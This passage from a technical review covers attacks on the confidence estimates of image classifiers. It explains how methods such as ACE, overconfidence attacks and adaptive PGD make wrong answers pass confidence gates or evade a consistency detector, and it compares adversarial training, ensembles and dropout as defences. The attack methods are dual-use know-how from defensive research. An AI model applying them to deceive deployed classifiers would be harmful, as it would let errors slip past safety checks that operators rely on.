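Softmax confidence can also stay high, or even rise, as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, trace this to the ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative values with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes each logit by a linear formula within each region. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where the logits change at constant rates. Suppose the gap between the logits of two classes there is 1 + 2t, where t measures how far the input has moved. Confidence is 73% at t = 0, 95% at t = 1 and 99.998% at t = 5, and it approaches 100% unless the leading logits grow at exactly the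 same rate. But pixel values stop at 255, so a photograph cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 stays close to the original image.

### Adversarially trained models and their ordinary counterparts

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate new attacks on the training images throughout training and teach the network to label the attacked images correctly. This method targets the label rather than the confidence, but Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) examined its side effect on confidence in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*.

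They collected 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to attacks, and paired each with a network of the same architecture that had ordinary training. Most of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the rest classify CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, while the adversarially trained ones had between about 41% and 67%. The adversarially trained networks were usually less accurate on unattacked images. In one pair, for example, accuracy was 89.7% with adversarial training and 95.1% without it.

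Grabinski and colleagues recorded each network's confidence in its right and wrong answers on unattacked images, under PGD, and under Square Attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Under PGD, their average confidence was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. The adversarially trained networks were less confident overall, and their average confidence hardly changed under Square Attack.

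The AUROC of confidence shows the reversal most clearly. These are the values for two architectures on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | Unattacked | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

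The formula for the margin may explain why ordinary networks end up so far below 0.5. With an L1 norm of 400 and a budget of 8/255, the attack lowers every margin by about 12.5. An image that starts with a margin of 4 is then misclassified with 99.98% confidence. Only images with unusually large margins are still classified correctly, and one that starts at 14 keeps its label with only 81% confidence. The network is therefore less confident in the answers that stay correct than in most of its errors.

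Adversarial training makes the output less sensitive to small changes. If it lowers the norm to 50, the same budget reduces each margin by about 1.6. The model then still classifies an image with a margin of 4 correctly, with 92% confidence, but misclassifies one with a margin of 1, with 64% confidence. The attacker still causes some errors but has little budget left to raise the model's confidence in them, so a gate can refuse them. Both norms are made up for illustration, and Grabinski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

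Their ECE figures are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, they report the following averages:

| Training | Unattacked | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| adversarial | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The ordinary networks' 0.67 on unattacked images cannot be ECE in the usual sense. Most of these networks classified 87 to 95% of those images correctly and were highly confident in their correct answers, which gives a small ECE however the bins are chosen. The figure also rose by only 0.01 under attack. In an earlier workshop version of the study, Grabinski and colleagues report accuracies of roughly 4 to 18% for these networks under PGD. ECE largely reflects lost accuracy in such a case, so it should have risen by something like 0.8. Their definition of ECE includes an exponent p, and if they used a large p, the figures would reflect the worst bins instead of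 the average gap, which might explain the discrepancy.

On CIFAR-100, the reported ECE under PGD was slightly lower for the ordinary networks (0.22) than for the adversarially trained ones (0.23). Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, and call it meaningless for ordinary networks under PGD. The confidence distributions and AUROC values they report are better evidence.

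Lower confidence also does not always mean better calibration. The workshop version describes adversarially trained networks as better calibrated, but the later version says this is not always true, especially on unattacked images, and claims only that they are consistently less overconfident. Two of the CIFAR-10 architectures, one that normalises its internal features and one that combines three networks, gave much lower confidence than the rest, with or without adversarial training. However, their confidence was too low on right answers and about the same on wrong ones.

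### How far the protection extends

Most of these adversarially trained networks were trained on PGD or a similar attack. Grabinski and colleagues also tested an unfamiliar attack, Square Attack, and concluded that adversarially trained networks overfit to the attacks used in training. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 networks, confidence under Square Attack separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well with adversarial and standard training, but only partly in both cases.

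Their results are mixed. In the four networks above, adversarial training raised the AUROC under Square Attack from 0.83 to 0.97 and from 0.91 to 0.98. The effect on accuracy differed by dataset. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks classified more images correctly under Square Attack than adversarially trained ones did. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 11.5%, while five adversarially trained networks kept between 42% and 61%. If overfitting to PGD fully explained the CIFAR-10 result, the same pattern should have appeared on ImageNet, although six networks are too few to settle this.

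Square Attack is also an easy test of confidence, because even an ordinary network has low confidence in many errors so close to the decision boundary. The results do not show how adversarially trained networks would respond to an unfamiliar attack that continues to raise confidence in the wrong answer after the image is misclassified.

Grabinski and colleagues also noticed that some components seemed to help. One adversarially trained network removed fine detail that would otherwise turn into false patterns when the network shrank images between layers. Its AUROC under PGD was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for another adversarially trained network of the same architecture. A network with adjustable activation functions instead of ReLUs had a similar advantage. The networks in each comparison also differed in their training, and Grabinski and colleagues call the evidence on activation functions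 sparse.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared adversarial training methods using the same architectures, training-image augmentations and attacks. It measured each network's accuracy and risk-coverage behaviour on unattacked images, under attack and under common corruptions such as noise. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made uncertainty a worse guide to which answers were wrong. With these methods, the remaining errors are more likely to get past a gate that rejects uncertain answers.

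This does not contradict the comparison with ordinary networks, because Sournac and colleagues compare adversarial training methods with one another. Adversarial training can be far better than none even if the most accurate method is not the best one for a gate. Sournac and colleagues also propose their own training method, which targets uncertainty directly, so they have some interest in showing that existing methods fall short.

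Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic. They measure the range of uncertainty values an attacker can produce from one image within a given budget, and argue from theory and from tests on RobustBench networks that adversarial training narrows it. A narrower range limits the attacker but does not guarantee that right answers keep higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, if an ordinary network gives a right answer 0.98 and a wrong one 0.70, an attacker who can move either by 0.3 can lower the right answer to 0.68 and raise the wrong one to 1. If adversarial training changes the two confidences to 0.65 and 0.60 and limits the attacker to 0.1, the attacker can still reverse their order, with 0.55 for the right answer and 0.70 for the wrong one. The protection adversarial training gives a gate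 therefore depends on the size of the range relative to the confidence gap between right and wrong answers.

### Telling attacked images from unattacked ones

In Kalita and Singh's tests on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks, none chosen for robustness, attacked images tended to get higher softmax confidence than unattacked ones, so low confidence would not have helped an operator spot them. Kalita and Singh attacked 500 images per run with ten steps of PGD and repeated each test three times with different samples. The AUROC for separating unattacked from attacked images by confidence was 0.37 at a budget of 2/255, as mentioned earlier, and fell to 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher confidence than a randomly chosen unattacked one about 98% of the time.

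An AUROC of 0.023 is as informative as one of 0.977, but with the ranking reversed, so the operator could treat very high confidence as a sign of attack. But that rule would also reject many of the classifier's best answers, and an attacker could avoid it by stopping earlier or choosing a modest κ.

Kalita and Singh's alternative is to alter each image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. The six alterations are slight rotation, slight blur, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise and JPEG compression. The consistency score averages two numbers: the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged, and 1 minus the average absolute change in confidence. If four of the six alterations keep the label and confidence changes by 0.2 on average, the score is (0.67 + 0.80)/2, or about 0.73. Blur and compression can remove part of an adversarial perturbation, so an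 attacked prediction is more likely to change than a clean one.

Before running the attacks, they predicted in writing that this score would detect attacked images better than confidence, and it did so in all 42 runs at every budget. The table gives the AUROC for telling unattacked from attacked images:

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
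| Consistency score, all six alterations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance from typical features | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Shift in internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The last two rows use the features the network computes just before its logits. One score measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of the classes, and the other measures how far the features move under the six alterations. The second score did better than the consistency score at every budget. The consistency score weakened as the budget grew, probably because a stronger attack pushes the image further past the boundary, where a mild alteration is less likely to bring it back. The choice of alteration also matters, since faint noise alone was nearly useless at 8/255.

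On unattacked images, the consistency score predicts errors less well than confidence does. For the same 14 networks, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.904, compared with 0.920 for confidence. It also needs seven passes through the network per image instead of one, which made classification 8 to 15 times slower in Kalita and Singh's timings. They explain the lower AUROC by noting that mild alterations shift the logits of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so whether the label changes depends mostly on the margin, which the operator already knows. An attack breaks this pattern by producing a large margin that does not withstand blurring or compression.

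They also use the margin to certify images. They estimate from a set of unlabelled images how far the six alterations usually shift the logits, then certify any new image whose margin is large enough that a change of label is unlikely. The guarantee held in all 84 runs on unattacked images, and at one setting 98.9% of the certified images were classified correctly, compared with 82.6% of the others. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. Attacked images do not, and PGD gives them the large margins that qualify an image for certification.

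### When the attacker knows about the consistency score

Kalita and Singh also ran an adaptive attack on four of the 14 networks, using 20 steps of PGD and a new objective:

loss on the right label − λ × average instability under the six alterations.

A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the new prediction stable. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so the attack computes gradients as if compression left the image unchanged. The table shows how often the attack changed the prediction, how well the consistency score distinguished attacked from unattacked images, and how well each score separated right from wrong answers among the attacked images.

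| Budget | λ | Prediction changed | Consistency: unattacked vs attacked | Consistency: right vs wrong | Confidence: right vs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

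With λ at 5, the attacked images look more stable than unattacked ones, and the detector fails completely. But the attack changes only 6 to 9% of the predictions, so the classifier still gives most of the images that escape detection their original label.

The middle setting is worse for the operator. With λ at 1 and a budget of 8/255, the attacker still changes 86% of the predictions, and detection falls to 0.67. The consistency score still distinguishes wrong attacked answers from right ones fairly well, at 0.79 compared with 0.11 for confidence, though the comparison includes relatively few right answers at this budget.

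Kalita and Singh do not claim that the score makes a classifier robust. They tested one adaptive objective, and say that a stronger attack, or one that weights its two aims differently, might fool the network while staying stable. They did not report an adaptive test of the shift in internal features, which was the best detector in their first experiment. They attacked only small CIFAR-10 images and used one trained version of each network, so their repeated runs vary the images but not the training.

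## The ACE attack, which reverses confidence without changing predictions

The Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) raises a classifier's confidence in its wrong answers and lowers its confidence in its right ones, without changing any of the answers. Galil and El-Yaniv published it in 2021, and one of their demonstrations was the network that was more confident about the binoculars than about the tank. Because accuracy stays the same, the attack harms only systems that use confidence to decide which answers to accept.

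### How the attack works

ACE computes a single gradient for each image, that of the network's confidence in its predicted class. The attacker then moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, in a direction that depends on whether the network was right:

- if the answer is wrong, new image = image + ε × sign of the gradient, which raises the confidence;
- if the answer is right, new image = image − ε × sign of the gradient, which lowers it.

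The attacker submits the new image to the classifier and checks the label. If the label is unchanged, he keeps the new image. If it has changed, he halves ε and tries again from the original. After 15 failures, he leaves the original unaltered.

Suppose a two-class classifier labels one image correctly with 82% confidence (a logit lead of 1.5) and another incorrectly with 65% confidence (a lead of 0.6). Suppose also that the L1 norm of the gradient is again 400, so a perturbation budget of 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 1.3/255, shifts each lead by 2. The attacker uses the full budget on the wrong answer, which raises its lead to 2.6 and its confidence to 93%. The same budget would reduce the right answer's lead to −0.5 and change its label, so the attacker uses half, which reduces the lead to 0.5 and the confidence to 62%. A system that accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence would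 now accept the wrong answer instead of the right one.

### Why such small changes are enough

Changing the first image's label requires removing its whole lead of 1.5, which takes a budget of 0.96/255. The attacker can put the two answers in the wrong order by moving each lead by only 0.45, half the difference between them, which takes 0.29/255. If both images respond equally strongly to a perturbation, reversing the confidence order of a right and a wrong answer always takes less than half the budget needed to change the right answer's label.

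The attack also does harm well before it reverses the whole confidence ranking. Once a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one, the operator of a gate has to refuse both, which lowers coverage, or accept both, which lets in an error. A larger budget creates more such pairs. By contrast, if a label-changing attack's budget is too small to change the label, the right answer stays in place.

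Galil and El-Yaniv add that a filter that looks for large perturbations is less likely to detect the attack. The attack also leaves overall accuracy unchanged, but an operator who regularly checked a sample of the accepted answers would see their error rate rise.

### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments attacked five ready-made networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Galil and El-Yaniv summarised each risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. The tables below give AURC as a percentage.

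Two reference points make these numbers easier to read. If confidence ranked the answers at random, AURC would equal the overall error rate e. If every wrong answer outranked every right one, the error rate would be 100% up to a coverage of e and would then fall as e/coverage, so the area would be

worst AURC = e + e × ln(1/e).

EfficientNetB0 gets 22.3% of the images wrong, so its worst possible AURC is 55.8%. These are the white-box results, with the last two columns calculated from each network's accuracy:

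| Network | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 28.2% | 63.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 22.9% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% | 26.5% | 61.7% |

At a budget of 0.0005, ranking predictions by confidence was already worse than ordering them at random for all five networks. At 0.005, the reversal was nearly complete. Log loss rose to between 3.0 and 3.8 times its original value, and the Brier score rose to between 1.9 and 2.5 times its original value.

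Galil and El-Yaniv describe the EfficientNet result in two inconsistent ways. In their introduction, they write that about 20% of the most confident predictions are wrong, but in their caption to the risk-coverage curves, they write that almost all of the 20% most confident predictions are wrong. The caption must be correct, because an AURC of 55.3%, when the maximum possible is 55.8%, means that hardly any of the most confident predictions are right.

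The smallest of these perturbations would be hard to use in practice. A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the image would round the perturbation away. The attacker would have to feed fractional pixel values directly into the network.

The black-box version is more realistic. The attacker computes the gradient on a substitute, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks, and asks the real classifier only for its label, before the change and after each attempt. It therefore works even against services that hide their confidence scores. The AURC results are:

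| Network | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% | 24.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% | 22.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 21.0% | 36.0% | 22.9% |
| VGG16 | 8.1% | 9.4% | 20.8% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

The attack affects ResNet50 most, probably because the substitutes share its architecture. For the other four models, ranking predictions by confidence is still slightly better than ranking them at random at a budget of 0.005, and becomes worse than random only at 0.05. A budget of 0.05 is 12.75/255, but the average change after the halvings was between 5/255 and 7.5/255, about the size of an ordinary label-changing attack. At this budget, log loss rose by 85 to 159% and the Brier score by 63 to 95%.

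A larger budget did not always do more harm. When a gate accepted more than 60% of VGG16's answers, the black-box attack produced more errors among them with a budget of 0.005 than with 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that ACE overshoots because it takes one long step along a gradient that is accurate only near the original image. They expect that many small steps, as in PGD, would fix this and make the attack stronger.

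### Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet

Softmax confidence is the simplest measure of uncertainty. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested the attack on three more elaborate measures, which might have resisted it better.

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same task. Under the white-box attack with a budget of 0.0005, AURC reached 26.9% for one ResNet50, 17.7% for an ensemble of three, 15.5% for five and 13.4% for ten. At 0.005, most of this advantage disappeared, and AURC was 53.3% for three networks and 51.1% for ten. In the black-box setting at 0.05, an ensemble of five reached 38.1% when the substitutes were other ResNet50 networks and 29.1% when they had different architectures. An ensemble therefore makes the attack harder mainly when the attacker has a very small budget or poor substitutes.

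Monte Carlo dropout runs an image through one network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and derives an uncertainty from the combined predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv measured that uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equal. At the 0.005 budget, they did more damage by attacking the plain softmax confidence with dropout switched off than by attacking the entropy directly. For MobileNetV2 with 30 passes, the softmax attack raised AURC to 62.3% and the entropy attack raised it to 58.8%. The attacked network's AURC was 62.5% without any dropout, so the extra passes gave no real protection. In the black-box setting, dropout helped a little, lowering the same network's AURC from 31.8% to 27.5% at a budget of 0.05.

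SelectiveNet has a separate output, the selector, that learns which answers to accept at a chosen coverage. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked it on CIFAR-10 in a white-box setting with a budget of 0.005. Before the attacks, a version built on ResNet18 accepted 64.8% of the images, and 0.12% of its accepted answers were wrong. At the same coverage, the error rate rose to 7.5% after an attack on the selector and 8.0% after an attack on the softmax confidence. For a version built on VGG16, the error rate rose from 0.67% to 7.7% and 8.3%, respectively.

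Those figures are close to the worst possible, even though they are milder than the ImageNet ones. The ResNet18 version misclassifies 5.17% of all images. If the selector accepted all of those errors at 64.8% coverage, the error rate among accepted answers would be 5.17/64.8, or 8.0%. The same calculation for VGG16 gives 8.3%. The softmax attack therefore got practically every error past the selector without having to target it.

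### Does the attacker need to know the right answers?

An attacker using ACE has to know whether each of the model's answers is right before choosing to raise or lower its confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this as a weakness for large-scale attacks. Even their black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the network, has the true label of every image.

Galil and El-Yaniv's first reply is that the attacker can use another accurate model in place of the correct answers, treating an answer as wrong wherever the two models disagree. They did not test this method. Some mistakes would not matter much. Suppose the victim gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the second model disagrees with 15 of the 20 wrong answers and, mistakenly, with 6 of the right ones. The attacker then raises confidence in 21 answers, 15 of which are wrong. The method misses errors that both models share, which could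 be a serious limitation, because networks trained on the same pictures may well fail on the same pictures.

The second reply is that some attackers don't care which predictions are correct. Someone who wants to ruin a lender could raise the model's confidence whenever it recommends a loan and lower it whenever it recommends a refusal. The recommended loans would then pass the confidence check whether or not the borrower will default.

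The objection also has little force against someone attacking with a picture of his own. He can usually see what it shows.

### Lowering uncertainty whatever the truth

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an overconfidence attack that lowers the uncertainty of every prediction, right or wrong. The most effective version, the stabilizing attack, uses PGD to raise the probability of the class the model already favours. A second version minimises the variance between the passes of a dropout network or the members of an ensemble. The paper compares both with an older attack that pushes the prediction towards the most likely wrong class. The older attack has to cross a decision boundary first, so uncertainty rises before it falls.

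In tests on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, the stabilizing attack reduced the uncertainty of dropout networks more than the other two attacks did, without lowering accuracy. An attack that raises confidence in every answer harms a gate less than ACE does. At worst, every answer passes, and the error rate among accepted answers equals the model's ordinary error rate, about 5% for the CIFAR-10 network above. ACE can raise the error rate further because it also makes the gate reject right answers.

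The overconfidence attack becomes more dangerous when the attacker supplies inputs that the classifier has no class for. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images, which were familiar to the models, with 900 unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, and perturbed only the CIFAR-100 images. As the perturbation budget grew, the models began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first. The attacker needs to know only that an image belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so he doesn't need labels.

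Ledda and colleagues also rank the defences differently from Galil and El-Yaniv. In their tests, deep ensembles were the least robust method and Monte Carlo dropout the most. At 8/255, the attacks cut the variance within an ensemble to around one millionth, compared with about one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different attacks and measures. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more robust than a single network without dropout, using one gradient step and measuring how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps and measured how low the uncertainty went, and a low variance can still rank answers correctly. But given the later result, the earlier one isn't enough reason to treat an ensemble as a defence.

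The same idea extends to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour. Minimising the variance worked poorly along the edges of objects, where the class changes, so the attack instead pushed every pixel towards the most common class in the picture, usually the background. Uncertainty then fell everywhere, at a budget of only 2/255. But the object disappears from the map, so this variant no longer preserves the labels. A doctor would see a map with no tumour and no sign of uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues show only a few example pictures and call this evidence preliminary.

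### Models built to report what they don't know

Before ACE, *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on the uncertainty estimates of Dirichlet-based models, which are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Such a model outputs a positive number for each class, roughly a count of the evidence for it. Each class's probability is its share of the total, and the total measures how much evidence the model has. With two classes, counts of 1 and 1 give each a probability of 50%, as do counts of 50 and 50, but the first pair means the model has little evidence, while the second means the input is familiar but ambiguous.

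They tested how well four models of this kind could tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect separation. Three of the models scored between 80 and 83, and the fourth scored 54. The attack then perturbed the house numbers to look familiar to the models, with an L2 budget of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 if spread evenly over the image. The scores fell to between 19 and 35.

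Ordinary label-changing attacks also distorted the models' uncertainty estimates. Under the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, two of the four models scored about 31 at distinguishing attacked images from unattacked ones, close to the lowest possible score with equal numbers of each. Their uncertainty was lower on the attacked images, the same reversal that Kalita and Singh later measured in softmax confidence.

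In a third result, the score for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from above 92 to below 40 in all four models at a budget of 0.5. Part of that fall reflects lost accuracy, because the score depends on how many right answers are left, and the attack had turned most right answers into wrong ones. ACE's results don't have this problem because ACE never changes accuracy.

In the 2020 version, training on attacked images (adversarial training) made the models more robust on familiar inputs or on unfamiliar ones, but not on both. The 2021 version by Kopetzki and colleagues reports that adversarial training had only a minor effect. It adds median smoothing, which scores an image by the median result over many noisy copies, and reports that this helped significantly.

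### Adversarial training, reconsidered

Later work has largely supported ACE's central claim, and Obadinma and colleagues adopted its rule of raising confidence in wrong answers and lowering it in right ones as one of their four calibration attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv's conclusion that adversarial training gives no significant protection has needed correcting. They had tested only one adversarially trained network, an EfficientNetB0, and even its white-box results were mixed. At a budget of 0.0005, its AURC rose to only 14.5%, half the figure for the ordinary network, but at 0.005 it reached 57.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 55.3%.

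In 2024 Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255, six times ACE's largest white-box budget. They reported signed calibration error, which shows whether confidence is above or below accuracy. The attack doesn't change the predicted labels, so a shift in this error is roughly the average change in confidence. Most of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident before the attack. The overconfidence attack shifted their error by 4 to 15 points, and only five ended up overconfident, by at most 6 points. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the shifts were larger, from 9 to 27 points, and four of eight networks became overconfident.

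This is good evidence that the confidence of such networks is harder to shift, but unlike ACE, the attack moves confidence in all answers in the same direction. It therefore doesn't test whether wrong answers can end up with more confidence than right ones. In a second experiment, which is closer to ACE, Ledda and colleagues perturbed images from ten unfamiliar classes to make them look familiar to six of the CIFAR-10 networks. Before the attack, the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images by entropy was between 0.82 and 0.84. At 8/255, it was still between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks. For the sixth, it fell to 0.35, although that network's accuracy under label-changing attacks was only 2 to 7 points below that of the others.

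## Four calibration attacks and their effect on calibration error

Galil and El-Yaniv judged ACE by the errors that get past a gate. Obadinma and colleagues also changed confidence without changing the predicted label, but measured the effect on expected calibration error (ECE). They built four attacks, ran them on two kinds of network and three image datasets, and tested a dozen defences. ECE rose steeply when an attack lowered confidence but usually fell when an attack raised confidence, even though confident wrong answers are the greater danger to a gate.

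### The four objectives

Each attack searches within the perturbation budget for an image that minimizes the attack's objective function. Here p is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, and K is the number of classes.

- The underconfidence attack minimises p minus the highest probability of any other class, which pulls the top two classes towards a tie.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p.
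- The maximum-miscalibration attack uses the overconfidence attack on wrong answers and the underconfidence attack on right ones. This is ACE's rule, and it too requires the true labels.
- The random-confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and pushes the confidence up or down towards it. The resulting scores look less extreme, but they say little about which answers are right.

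The query-based version adapts Square Attack. It leaves out the opening stripes, which often change the label, and keeps a new square only if it lowers the objective without changing the label. The search ends when the objective drops below 0.01 or after 1,000 steps. The budget is 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 12.75/255, which is larger than the usual 8/255.

The gradient-based version takes ten steps of PGD with the same budget. PGD steps are often large enough to flip the label, and an attack that rejects those steps makes little progress. Obadinma and colleagues therefore drop a share of each update at random, with a dropout value of 0.95 when the attack lowers confidence and 0.2 when it raises confidence.

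### How high ECE can go

Suppose a classifier has accuracy q, and the maximum-miscalibration attack works perfectly. Every wrong answer then has a confidence of 1, a gap of 1 from its accuracy of 0. Every right answer has the lowest confidence a winning class can have, 1/K, where all the classes practically tie. That leaves a gap of 1 − 1/K. The two groups fall into different bins, so nothing cancels:

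ECE = q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K.

With 100 classes and an accuracy of 0.881, this ceiling is 0.991.

An attack that pushes every answer to full confidence produces a much lower ECE. All the answers fall in one bin with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of q, so ECE is 1 − q, or 0.119 for the same classifier. Pushing every answer down to 1/K gives an ECE of q − 1/K, or 0.871. An attack on an accurate classifier can therefore raise ECE far more by lowering confidence in every answer than by raising it. An attack that raises confidence only in wrong answers can push ECE above 1 − q, as in the earlier worked example, where accuracy was 80% and ECE reached 0.227.

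In practice, the maximum-miscalibration attack reached an ECE of 0.606 on that classifier. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the 1,000-step limit, but in their tests ECE had nearly levelled off by 500 steps and rose little more with 5,000. The underconfidence objective is a more likely cause. It reaches its minimum when two classes have 50% each, so the search stops there, even though confidence could in principle fall to 1%. If every right answer stopped at 50% confidence and every wrong one reached 100%, ECE would be about 0.56.

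### When more confidence means less calibration error

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The images came from CIFAR-100, from Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 classes) and from a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Obadinma and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each set and averaged over three trained versions of each model. These are the ECE values for the query-based attacks:

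| Model and images | Accuracy | No attack | Over-confidence | Under-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.124 | 0.540 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.361 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.396 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
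| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.426 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.459 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The ECE in the first row, 0.124, is above the 0.119 that full confidence should give. The choice of images probably explains the difference, since the attack rejects any step that changes a label and so cannot have lowered accuracy. When nearly all answers are overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Mean confidence after the attack was 0.996, which implies an accuracy of about 0.872 on the attacked images, 0.9 points below the 0.881 that the 0.119 figure assumes. With 500 images, the standard error of accuracy is about 1.4 points, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

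The overconfidence attack lowered ECE in four of the six cases, even though it raised mean confidence in all six. The reason is the sign of the error before the attack:

| Model and images | Mean confidence, before → after | Confidence minus accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.916 → 0.996 | +0.035 → +0.115 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.936 → 0.992 | −0.030 → +0.026 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 0.980 → 0.998 | +0.008 → +0.026 |
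| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.882 → 0.974 | −0.053 → +0.039 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.825 → 0.881 | −0.136 → −0.080 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.922 → 0.976 | −0.025 → +0.029 |

The four models whose ECE fell were underconfident before the attack. On Caltech-101, the ResNet started 3.0 points underconfident and ended 2.6 points overconfident. Its confidence rose by 5.6 points, but its ECE changed by less than one point because ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error. The gradient-based attack and a third version, which limits the L2 norm of the perturbation, lowered ECE in the same four cases.

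A falling ECE says nothing reassuring about the wrong answers. Their average confidence has a minimum that follows from the numbers above. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 1, the wrong ones would have to average at least

(mean confidence − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy).

On Caltech-101, the ResNet's average confidence in its wrong answers is at least 0.026/0.034, or 0.76. This minimum assumes that its confidence in right answers averages 1. If that average were 0.995, the wrong answers would average about 0.91. On CIFAR-100 the ResNet's minimum is 0.97, so at least about two-thirds of its errors would pass a confidence threshold of 0.90. An operator who watched accuracy and ECE on Caltech-101 would have seen no change in accuracy and a slightly lower ECE.

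Obadinma and colleagues attribute the overconfidence attack's small effect on ECE to the models' high accuracy, and expect the attack to do more harm to less accurate models. This is true if harm is measured by ECE, because 1 − q grows as accuracy falls. But a highly accurate model that makes its few mistakes at 0.99 confidence can still be dangerous behind a confidence gate.

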